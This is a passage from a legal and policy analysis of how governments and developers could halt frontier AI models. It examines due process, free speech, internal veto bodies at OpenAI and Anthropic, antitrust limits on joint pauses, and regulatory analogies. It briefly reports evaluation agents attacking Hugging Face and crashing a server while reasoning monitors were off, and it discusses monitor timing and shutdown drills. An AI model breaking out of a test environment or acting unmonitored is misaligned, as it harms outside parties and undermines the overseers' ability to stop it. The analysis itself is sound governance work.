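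Two cases help show how quickly the later hearing must come. In Barry v. Barchi (1979), New York had suspended a horse trainer for 15 days after his horse failed a drug test. The Court accepted the immediate suspension but objected that the law didn't ensure a prompt hearing, so he could have served the whole penalty before getting a decision. In FDIC v. Mallen (1988), the Court allowed up to 90 days for a decision on a bank president's suspension, but a grand jury had already charged him with a crime, so an independent body had found grounds for suspicion. A secretary acting on his own staff's report has no such independent finding, which makes a long wait harder to defend.

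Secrecy also limits the hearing a company gets. In 2012, President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held in 2014 that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let the company respond. By that standard, a letter that gives a developer no specifics would be vulnerable to legal challenge unless the emergency left no time to explain.

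Mark and Scher argue that a developer has a legitimate claim to due process only if the law gives it some entitlement, not just a hope of selling its model. Congress could therefore give developers fewer rights before approval than after launch. A developer would answer that it has already spent heavily on the model before approval. Halting a finished model might also require the government to pay compensation, a question Mark and Scher leave aside.

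### Is a halt a restraint on speech?

A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before it happens, and American courts are very suspicious of such orders. Whether an order to halt an AI model counts as a prior restraint depends on what the government is stopping.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms developers write, because engineers use them to explain ideas to one another. They think it probably doesn't protect model weights, which instruct machines rather than people. They compare weights to object code, the version of a program that computers run. In a 1990s case about an encryption program, a federal appeals court treated the human-readable source code as speech but did not extend that treatment to object code. The decision isn't binding on other courts, and the Supreme Court has never settled the question.

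There are good arguments on the other side. A developer that publishes weights may want researchers to study and modify them, which looks more like publishing than selling a machine. People also use models to write, and they have a right to receive information as well as express it. Mark and Scher accept that text a person produces with a model is probably protected speech. The Harvard Law Review notes that Legion LegalTech relied on a related protection in the emergency powers statute in the June lawsuit, arguing that Fable's outputs were "informational materials" that the president may not restrict.

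If the First Amendment applies, the legal test depends on the reason for the halt. A rule against models that can break into hospital networks regulates what the models do, so courts would probably ask only whether it served an important public interest and left people other ways to communicate. But if the rule is against models that explain how to make a biological weapon, it regulates the content of their answers, and the government would need a compelling interest and a narrow rule. Mark and Scher think the government could meet that test. They cite Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods, without requiring proof of an imminent attack.

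The line isn't always clear. Mark and Scher acknowledge that current models mostly produce text, and that safety training can accidentally change a model's political tone. A hostile official could describe political disagreement as a safety problem. An order to halt Wren because it criticised the president would almost certainly be unlawful. So would a halt meant to punish Larkfield's executives for their own public statements, even if the model had no protection.

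The TikTok case helps the government. In January 2025, the Supreme Court assumed that banning the app affected speech but unanimously upheld the ban, because Congress had acted to stop China from collecting data on Americans. The case is much less help to an official who halts a model by letter, because Congress had passed the ban as a statute after long debate and judges reviewed it before it took effect.

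According to Mark and Scher, a licensing system that affects speech may need clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court and a burden of proof on the government. The unpublished 2026 framework would have trouble meeting the requirement for clear standards. In the leading case, Freedman v. Maryland (1965), the Court said that a film censor must, within a short fixed time, either approve a film or go to court to stop it. This procedure is similar to a provisional order that lapses unless a judge confirms it.

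Restricting the publication of research is harder to justify. If the government tried to stop Larkfield from publishing a paper on how it trained Wren, it would have to show that the paper would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. A federal judge blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb on similar grounds in 1979, but the government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. A halting statute should therefore cover models, not scientific papers.

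### Designs that would probably survive

All the designs below assume a clear statute, published standards and a prompt hearing.

| Design | Why it should survive | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| A cabinet secretary orders the halt, and a court can reverse it | The president controls the secretary, and a judge can correct him | The president can prevent a justified halt or demand an unjustified one |
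| An official's order lapses unless a judge confirms it within two weeks | The official answers to the president, and the judge decides a real dispute | The judge may misunderstand the evidence, and nobody can make the official act |
| A commission needs four of five votes to confirm a halt | The president can dismiss its members | He can also prevent every halt by dismissing two of them |
| An examiner in the legislative branch publishes her findings | She can't order anything | Her access to private developers is uncertain, and Congress can cut her budget |
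| A halt ends after 60 days unless Congress extends it by law | Congress acts only through legislation | Congressional inaction can free a dangerous model |

The judge-confirmed order is probably the best choice for the halt, and it would work well with an examiner in the legislative branch. The judge would be independent of the president without an exception to Slaughter, and a fast ruling would answer most due process and speech objections. Congress could assign these cases to a small group of federal judges with security clearances and technical advisers.

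But a judge can't start a case, and the executive generally decides when the federal government sues. If the president wants to protect Larkfield, neither the judge nor the examiner can order Wren offline. Congress could partly fill this gap by letting state attorneys general, who don't work for the president, ask a federal court for a halt. It has let them sue under federal antitrust law since 1976. To prevent a flood of weak cases, Congress could allow such a suit only after the public examiner had reported a serious danger and the responsible federal official had failed to act within a few days.

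## Giving someone inside the company the power to stop a release

A developer can stop its own model without a statute, a hearing or a judge. Its staff can also act during training, when outsiders may not know the model exists. But the person with the power to stop a release usually works for the people who want it to go ahead, so it matters a lot who appoints that person and who can dismiss them.

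### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and left its original nonprofit in control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities and could have fought the change in court. They agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments from OpenAI.

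OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a group of directors on the nonprofit's board. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained the same commitment and announced the end of her review in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI (2025) had already said in February that the committee could delay releases, so the attorneys general mainly turned a company policy into a promise that OpenAI can't easily withdraw.

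Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main safety policy, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which management can approve or reject. The board's Safety and Security Committee can overrule management.

The nonprofit's board chooses the committee's members from among its own directors, and it also appoints and can remove the company's directors. The committee had four members when Fortune (2025) profiled its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter. He is not allowed to sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and see its papers. Every other director of the nonprofit, including Altman, sits on both boards, according to a compliance review by two advocacy groups, Not For Private Gain (2026). When the nonprofit's directors supervise the company, they are therefore mostly supervising themselves. OpenAI promised that by late October 2026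 a second director would sit only on the nonprofit's board, but it had not named one by September.

On safety questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits. This rule protects a director who votes for an expensive delay. It does less to restrain one who votes against a delay, because that director's reasons are hard to prove.

Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and that its requests for more information had held up other releases. He said nobody had pushed back. OpenAI hasn't explained which models were involved or what worried the committee, but his testimony is still the best public evidence from any large developer that an internal power to stop releases works.

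OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, but it doesn't need permission. However, OpenAI agreed that the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt releases, so the attorney general could argue in the San Francisco court named in the agreement that removing that power would be a breach. Neither side can end the agreement alone. A board that wanted to weaken the committee could more simply appoint weaker members.

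Even full legal control may not be enough to stop a release. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all of the company's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within a week Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted against him were gone. That dispute wasn't about a particular release, but a committee thinking of blocking a valuable model would surely remember it.

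### The July attack and the August pause

The attack on Hugging Face was a harder test for the committee than an ordinary launch, because OpenAI wasn't releasing anything. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the cyber evaluations three days later.

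Outsiders don't know whether anyone told the committee. Its members are part-time and have no publicly known staff of their own, so they probably depend on management to bring problems to them. The committee also has a general contractual right to approve the company's safety and security actions, which might cover a decision to resume an evaluation, but OpenAI hasn't published the contract.

In August the company did stop some of its own work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and a hold on its largest planned training run. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, ten days after the announcement. The pause delayed the company's work and cost it money, but it came after the attack, when continuing would have been hard to defend. OpenAI didn't say who ordered the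 pause or whether anyone had argued against it.

OpenAI also adopted a much better trigger for pausing. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses what happened in June, when doubt led to the evaluation continuing.

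The rule works only if the monitors are running, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors of the agents' written reasoning did not run on the evaluations in July. The rule also has to work quickly. The agents took more than 17,000 actions against Hugging Face in a weekend, or about 350 an hour if spread evenly over 48 hours. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting something. If the decision to stop took another 30 minutes, the agents could still take a few hundred actions in that time.

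### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's assessment of catastrophic risk is adequate and whether to go ahead with development or release. The officer, a member of staff, also oversees the policy and receives reports of violations. Anthropic gave the job to Kaplan, one of its founders, in October 2024, but the policy doesn't name the current holder. It also doesn't specify who can dismiss the officer or what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. If the chief executive can dismiss the officer, as he can most employees, the officer's approval is a weak check on him.

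The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally hear about the decision afterwards. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint a majority of its directors. Both bodies must approve a risk report in advance only if a major part of the case for going ahead is "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose similar risks. Requiring a second approval in that case is sensible, because a company in a race will always find that argument tempting.

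The trustees have no general veto over releases. They can ask for an outside review of a risk report, and since April 2026 Anthropic has needed their approval for its choice of reviewers. Their strongest power is indirect, since they choose directors who could replace the chief executive. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

The board can amend the policy after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. The February rewrite changed the most. In the original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. It now commits to delaying a highly capable model in only two situations:

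- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. It will then wait until its own are at least as good.

Anthropic's reason, which is a serious one, is that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace. But neither commitment applies in a close race with one reckless competitor, which is roughly the situation the company fears. Anthropic (2026) made explicit in April that the company remains free to pause anyway.

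The same two executives also propose changes to the trigger. A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI research appears to be doubling the pace of AI progress. In July, Anthropic clarified that the second condition isn't met if AI is only offsetting a slowdown that has other causes. A month later, the company's confidential central estimate was that AI had sped up its research by a factor of just under two. There may be a good technical reason for the clarification, but someone other than the people who must obey the threshold should probably have the final say on its wording.

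Anthropic has held models back, most obviously in April, when it kept Mythos from the public. But it doesn't appear to have disclosed a case in which the officer, the board or the Trust stopped a release that the chief executive wanted.

The company's staff may be a better check than its formal bodies. At least 200 employees must see the full risk reports, so many people might notice if an executive misrepresented a serious risk. Staff can report violations anonymously, and if the complaint is about the officer, a director must be among those who can receive it.

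### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

A Launch Review forum approves model releases at Google DeepMind, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). An AGI Futures Council of senior managers and Alphabet directors also advises the company on long-term risks. Google doesn't name the forum's members in the report or explain who can overrule or replace them, and it hasn't announced any release that the forum refused.

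Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. Google can still release a model that reaches one if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. For misuse risks, its reviewers may take into account that similar models with few safeguards are already public, which is the marginal risk argument again. The framework requires safeguards against misuse only for external release, although Google must still protect the weights of models used internally. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the April version, calls the governance section thin and objects that it relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

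Meta, Microsoft and xAI have also published safety frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Microsoft's framework leaves the final decision to executive officers or their delegates. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes at Meta, so he can overrule any internal decision to stop a release. Elon Musk has similar power over xAI. No internal body at any of the three companies is publicly known to have blocked a frontier model on safety grounds.

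California can penalise a large developer for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53, but OpenAI and Anthropic both keep their most ambitious policies separate from the documents they write to comply with that law. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. Not For Private Gain point out that OpenAI's compliance document omits the commitment to stop further development of a model with critical capabilities. A regulator therefore can't easily enforce the promises that matter most for a halt. The power of OpenAI's committee is an exception, because the company promised it to two attorneys general.

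### A named owner, a supervisor and two clocks

Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish who can stop what, and eventually to give an outsider a stop of their own.

They would start with a written record of every consequential decision, made before anyone acts on it. The record would name the person who decided and describe the evidence, the objections and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. The public would get a summary that names the decision-maker but not the objectors, so that a junior engineer could object safely. The record would also cover earlier choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor. Such a record would have named the person at OpenAI who decided on 27 June to let the evaluation continue.

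The next proposal is a supervisor who works inside the company but doesn't report to its chief executive. The supervisor could stop a training run above a set amount of compute, the release of a model above a set capability level, or the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. A concern would go to a named senior manager, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit for each step.

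The third measure is a pair of published times, one for building a model and one for checking it. Suppose Larkfield builds a new version of Wren every 90 days, but its reviewers need 120 days to check each one. When Larkfield finishes the fourth version on day 360, the reviewers are only 30 days into checking the third. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this backlog "review debt". They would have each developer announce in advance which checks it must finish before it takes the next step, though they don't think checking must always be faster than building.

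A company could publish all this without waiting for its competitors. The supervisor's power to stop a release would come later, through a contract, and a law would eventually make it permanent. The paper's precedent is the New York clearing house, which, before the United States had a central bank, inspected its member banks and could expel them.

### Who would enforce the contract?

If Larkfield released Wren despite a stop, it would breach its contract with the independent body, which would have to sue. Courts usually award money for a breach, but the independent body would lose no money from the release. The contract would therefore need to let it seek an urgent court order, which a judge would have to grant before Larkfield published the weights. Larkfield could also refuse to renew the contract. The clearing house had more power over its members because a bank that lost its membership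 had trouble settling payments. An AI developer that left a safety body would lose little unless insurers, cloud providers or large customers insisted on membership.

OpenAI's agreement with California avoids some of these problems, because the other party is a public official who can sue, and OpenAI can't leave the agreement without that official's consent. But OpenAI signed it because it wanted the state's approval for its restructuring, and other developers may never need that kind of approval.

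A shared supervisor that could delay several competitors' products might also raise antitrust concerns, even if it acted only for safety. Congress could exempt it, which is another reason the contract probably can't achieve much without a law. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that their arrangement needs legislation to last.

They also seem too optimistic about the first step. They expect little harm to a company that goes first, but a document naming the person who overrode a warning is what California's lawyers would want in their case against OpenAI. A developer's own lawyers might advise it to keep the record vague and have the real discussion elsewhere. The authors would judge a decision by whether it was reasonable at the time, not by its outcome, but a jury looking at a damaged hospital network might be less forgiving.

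A supervisor can also make either kind of mistake, by stopping safe models or by failing to stop dangerous ones. Someone needs to be able to correct her quickly if she stops safe models. A supervisor who never stops anything costs money without making releases safer. The paper gives the example of Switzerland's financial regulator, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and worried about the bank for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

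### What happened to people who objected in 2026

On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

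Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages and the investigation's findings. A company may have good reason to dismiss a safety researcher who mishandles secrets. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, other employees still have to guess which remarks to an embedded evaluator will count as a breach. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or to responsible colleagues, but it doesn't include outside evaluators among the listed recipients. A developer could reassure its staff by agreeing in writing what they may tell an evaluator, and by having someone outside management review any dismissal that involves such contact.

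Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September. He said the laboratories were racing towards self-improving systems and "gambling with our lives", as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing alignment, stayed, though he publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. This is some evidence that Anthropic tolerates blunt criticism, at least from a senior researcher, but it doesn't show that his criticism could stop a training run.

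David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. The August pause partly supports that reply, but the company's record in June and July supports Robinson's criticism.

None of the five people who left OpenAI or Anthropic is known to have held the power to stop a release, or to have asked for a stop and been refused. Their cases are therefore weak evidence about whether Kolter's committee or Anthropic's officer would act. They are better evidence that some well-informed employees doubted that the internal channels were enough. Resigning gets public attention, but it also removes someone from the company who might have objected to the next model.

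### A short test for an internal stop

Four questions are enough to compare the arrangements at the three leading developers.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the stop? | Safety and Security Committee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Launch Review forum |
| Who can remove them? | The nonprofit's board | The board can remove the chief executive; the rule for the officer isn't public | Not public |
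| What triggers it? | The committee's judgment, or an unresolved security alarm | The two executives' judgment of the risks | A capability level, then a judgment of the remaining risk |
| Has anyone used or rehearsed it? | Two formal delays, according to Kolter | No known use against the chief executive's wishes | No known refusal |

The power to stop a release should belong to a named person or small group with a fixed term, whose pay doesn't rise with the company's share price. If the chief executive can dismiss them, it is safer to treat their decisions as only advice. The conditions for stopping a release should be clear enough that an outsider with the same evidence could tell whether the company had ignored them.

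A high number of stops isn't necessarily a good sign, since it may mean the company keeps bringing forward unsafe models. Rosenbacke and colleagues would rather count the decisions that changed after someone objected. If nobody has ever needed the stop, the company can rehearse it in front of an outside observer. At Larkfield, the person with the power to stop a release could order a group of Wren agents offline on an ordinary working day, without warning the engineers. The observer would time the shutdown, check that every agent had stopped, and note whether anyone senior tried to get the order withdrawn.

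## Where comparisons with state institutions fail for private developers

People who design an internal stop often borrow the vocabulary of government. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argues that AI companies need more separation of power than private firms usually have, and mentions the East India Company as an earlier company that took on some features of a state. Anthropic uses the word "constitution" for its main document on how Claude should behave. Such comparisons help show which checks a company lacks, but they mislead when readers assume that a committee of directors is as independent as a court, or that an AI regulator could simply copy the aviation regulator.

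### Company bodies and branches of government

The public elects a legislature but not a company's board of directors, which shareholders usually choose. The public doesn't elect the bodies that appoint directors at OpenAI and Anthropic either. A board does resemble a legislature in that it votes, approves budgets and can dismiss the chief executive, much as a parliament can bring down a prime minister.

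Both companies are public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must balance profit against a public mission. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and they generally need to own together at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if the company is listed. Suppose Larkfield were such a corporation and a criminal used Wren against a hospital. The hospital might be able to sue for its losses, but it couldn't ask a judge to make Larkfield's directors balance profit against the mission.

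Like a court, a safety committee can have the final word over management. But outsiders cannot bring cases to it as they can to a judge, and it mostly hears what management tells it. It can also keep its reasons private, while a judge usually has to explain her ruling in public. Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a better comparison, a rocket launch, in which every station has to report before lift-off and a single "no-go" holds the countdown. This describes a veto without implying that whoever holds it is impartial.

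The word "constitution" causes the most confusion. Anthropic uses it for the 84-page document it published in January 2026 and uses to train Claude. *The Code Is Not the Law* (Klaassen and Schroeder, 2026) argues against the comparison because in a state, different people write, enforce and interpret the laws, whereas Anthropic does all three. The document gives users no enforceable rights. Their contracts and Anthropic's usage policies bind them, and Anthropic can amend those too. Andy Hall, a political economist who studies constitutions, calls the document "enlightened absolutism, written down" in an excerpt published by The Volokh Conspiracy (*AI and Constitutions, from My Hoover Institution Colleague Andy Hall*, 2026).

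Anthropic can also choose which models its constitution applies to. Klaassen and Schroeder report that a spokesperson said models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". National constitutions often allow exceptions for defence, but a court can usually decide whether the government has exceeded those exceptions.

Anthropic has good reason to keep Claude's constitution easy to change. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* attributes part of the US Constitution's strength to the difficulty of amending it, but says it is far too early for Anthropic to bind itself in that way. If the company discovers that a passage makes Claude behave badly, it should be able to rewrite the passage that week. The same flexibility would seriously weaken a promise to stop a dangerous release. A developer should therefore keep that promise separate, in something it can't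 change alone, as OpenAI did in its agreement with California.

Internal auditors and the inspectors general in US government departments both work inside the organisations they examine. But inspectors general also report to Congress twice a year, and the president must give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons before dismissing one. A company's internal auditor normally reports to the board, and the company needn't tell anyone else if it dismisses her.

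Even in government, inspectors general have less job security than the law suggests. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without the required notice. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors. Still, Trump couldn't take back anything they had already reported to Congress, so an auditor's right to report to outsiders may matter more than formal job security.

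| | Board | Safety committee | Model's "constitution" | Internal auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants the authority | Shareholders, a trust or a nonprofit, under corporate law | Usually the board | The developer | The board or management |
| Who can change the rules | Directors and shareholders | Usually the board | The developer | The board |
| Who pays and dismisses the checker | The company pays; whoever elects the directors can usually remove them | The company pays; whoever appoints the members can remove them | There is no separate checker | The company |
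| Can outsiders enforce the rule | Generally only shareholders | California can at OpenAI; elsewhere rarely | No | Rarely |

None of the four gives a vote to users or to the people a model might harm.

### Constitutional rights and private companies

The US Constitution mostly restrains governments. In Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck (2019), a private nonprofit that ran New York's public-access television channels had suspended two film-makers, who said this was because of their views. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the First Amendment didn't apply to the nonprofit. As Constitutional Law Reporter (2019) explains, a private body may have to respect constitutional rights if it exercises powers that traditionally belong only to the state, or if the government compels its action or is closely involved in it.

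Training AI models has never been the state's exclusive job, so a developer is unlikely to meet that test. Licensing developers wouldn't change this, since Freedom Forum's *‘Congress Shall Make No Law’* lists government-licensed businesses among the things that are not state action. Larkfield's users would still have no constitutional right to free speech or a fair hearing against Larkfield.

Staff at private developers also lack the First Amendment protection, itself limited, that public employees have against dismissal for speaking as citizens about matters of public concern. In Garcetti v. Ceballos (2006), the Supreme Court held that this protection doesn't cover what public employees say as part of their official duties. Tomek Korbak's argument that talking to METR was his job might therefore have hurt him in a government laboratory. AI researchers need a statute or contract that specifically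 protects what they tell an evaluator, because even the constitutional rights of public employees might not cover it.

Customers are in a similar position. Legion LegalTech could sue the government over the June order because officials had caused the shutdown. If Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 on its own initiative, Legion would have had to rely mainly on its contract. Klaassen and Schroeder ask what a hospital could do if a developer changed a model's rules after staff had built their work around it. That depends on the hospital's contract, and most customers have little power to negotiate terms.

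Meanwhile, the developer does have constitutional rights against the government. An essay in Lawfare predicts that governments will try to revise AI constitutions, since these documents shape how models behave, and that this will raise First Amendment questions. A law that told Larkfield which values to teach Wren would be much easier to challenge than one that required Larkfield to give an independent person the power to delay a release.

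### What a developer loses by stopping

A state that restrains itself keeps its monopoly on force. If Congress makes it harder for the police to search homes, for example, no rival police force takes their place. But a developer that stops a release may lose its customers to a competitor.

How much this matters depends on the danger and the developer's lead. Suppose Wren is 12 weeks ahead of a rival model that will have the same hacking ability but no safeguards.

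- Larkfield needs two weeks to fix Wren's safeguards. It can wait and still launch first.
- The fix takes 20 weeks. Larkfield's restraint keeps the ability off the market for only 12 weeks, because the rival then releases its model. Larkfield loses 20 weeks of sales and its lead.
- Larkfield has no lead. Its restraint doesn't keep the ability off the market at all.

If a law barred both companies from releasing such a model without safeguards, the public would get the full 20 weeks of protection and Larkfield would probably still launch first.

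Competition is a much weaker excuse for continuing when the danger comes from the developer's own conduct. If Larkfield's agents keep breaking into other companies' computers during tests, stopping the tests removes that danger whatever its rivals do. OpenAI's pause in August was largely a response to this kind of danger. An internal veto is therefore most likely to hold when the repair is quick, the company has a clear lead or the fault is its own, and least likely in a close race towards an ability that several companies are about to have.

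Developers have tried to escape the race by asking one another to stop. A 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no laboratory paused (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). In 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Fortune, 2026). In September *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.

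Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when Amodei wrote this. A uniform slowdown tends to protect whoever is ahead. That is a good reason not to let Anthropic decide how fast AI development goes, but the underlying problem is still real.

Governments also compete with one another, which limits the contrast between states and private developers. Rosenbacke and colleagues note Amodei's view that democracies will slow down only so far because they feel they must stay ahead of China. An American law could stop American developers from racing one another, but it would not bind Chinese companies.

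### Whether competitors may agree to stop

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits and harms of an agreement between competitors, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, which a joint pause by AI developers closely resembles.

Felstead considers a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models. They resume once they meet set safety thresholds. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, antitrust law raises little concern, but no company can rely on the others to pause. A formal agreement would be more dependable, but a court might automatically rule it illegal. A shared auditor, with whom each company signs a separate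 contract, falls between these options in both dependability and antitrust risk. A plaintiff would use the commitments and checks that make a pause work to prove an illegal agreement.

Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, but a company's lawyers would still have to plan for years of litigation and triple damages.

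On 18 September four consumers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of their products. The case, Buist v. Anthropic, relies almost entirely on public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The plaintiffs cite both remarks as evidence that the companies knew the antitrust risk, but don't allege that their safety concerns are fake.

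The companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The administration dismissed the request, according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, and one warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Many of the experts favoured official guidance instead, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan.

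Guidance would be useful for sharing test methods and incident reports. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law already leaves companies more room for such work than the waiver argument suggests. But a business review letter doesn't stop consumers from suing, so it wouldn't have prevented a case like Buist. Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute requiring every frontier developer to stop at specified capability thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a contract that takes effect only when a set number of developers have signed. This removes the disadvantage of signing first, but the antitrust risk remains.

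### Aircraft, drugs and reactors

Amodei would model AI regulation on agencies such as the FAA. David Sacks replied that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices that issue American driving licences (Fortune, 2026). Two historical cases partly support Amodei. Brundage and colleagues write that aviation leaders championed the 1926 law that introduced federal certification because they thought the industry couldn't reach its commercial potential without it. Drug approval became mandatory only after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. Neither case proves that the same methods would work for AI, which differs from these industries in several ways.

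| | Stability of the product | Accepted tests | Number of firms | Pace | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | A design can last decades | Detailed standards for parts and software | A few makers of large jets | Years for a new design | Regulators can ground a fleet |
| Drugs | The active ingredient stays the same | Controlled trials | Hundreds | Typically 7–8 years | A recall works, but patients may not recover |
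| Nuclear power | A reactor can run for 40 years or more | Engineering models and inspections | A few dozen US operators at most | Years to license and build | Operators can shut a reactor down but can't undo a leak |
| Banking | Assets and debts change daily | Capital and liquidity ratios | More than 4,000 in the US | Slow, until depositors panic | The state can sell or close a failed bank |
| Frontier AI | New models every few months | None for loss of control | About five | Months | Easy for a hosted model, impossible for published weights |

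*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that the FAA approves an aircraft's design and then separately approves the manufacture of copies. This works because the copies stay close to the approved design. Copies of an AI model are even more alike, but the developer soon replaces the model and can change its safeguards overnight.

Aviation also has better tests. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) cites DO-178, the standard for aircraft software, as evidence that regulators can set verifiable thresholds for very complex systems. But DO-178 requires engineers to trace the software through its whole development, and nobody can trace a model's behaviour to particular weights in that way. Aviation hasn't solved this problem either. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a mismatch between aviation's fixed, document-based stages and the trial and error of machine learning,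 and cites a review that found no single certification method sufficient for all safety-critical uses. A new AI regulator that copied the FAA would therefore adopt methods that don't yet fit AI. The FAA's rules on reporting incidents would transfer more easily, because they don't depend on understanding the product first.

Drug approval puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer and widens access in stages, from a small group of people to hundreds and then thousands. A limited preview of an AI model resembles an early drug trial, but a trial measures effects on the people who take the drug, whereas a hacking model mostly endangers people who never use it. Examiners can learn little about what criminals would do with Wren from a month of good behaviour by 100 trusted companies, so they have to imitate the criminals themselves.

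The comparison with drug regulation also fails on pace. Amodei estimates that a drug typically takes 7–8 years to get through the pipeline, and he expects AI to overload the system with new medicines. If Larkfield builds a new version of Wren every 90 days, it would finish about 28 more in seven years. Faster officials wouldn't solve the problem, because trials take up much of a drug's time in the pipeline. Even a quick review of an AI model would face disputes about what to measure, which *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes as more contested for AI than a clinical endpoint or an airworthiness standard.

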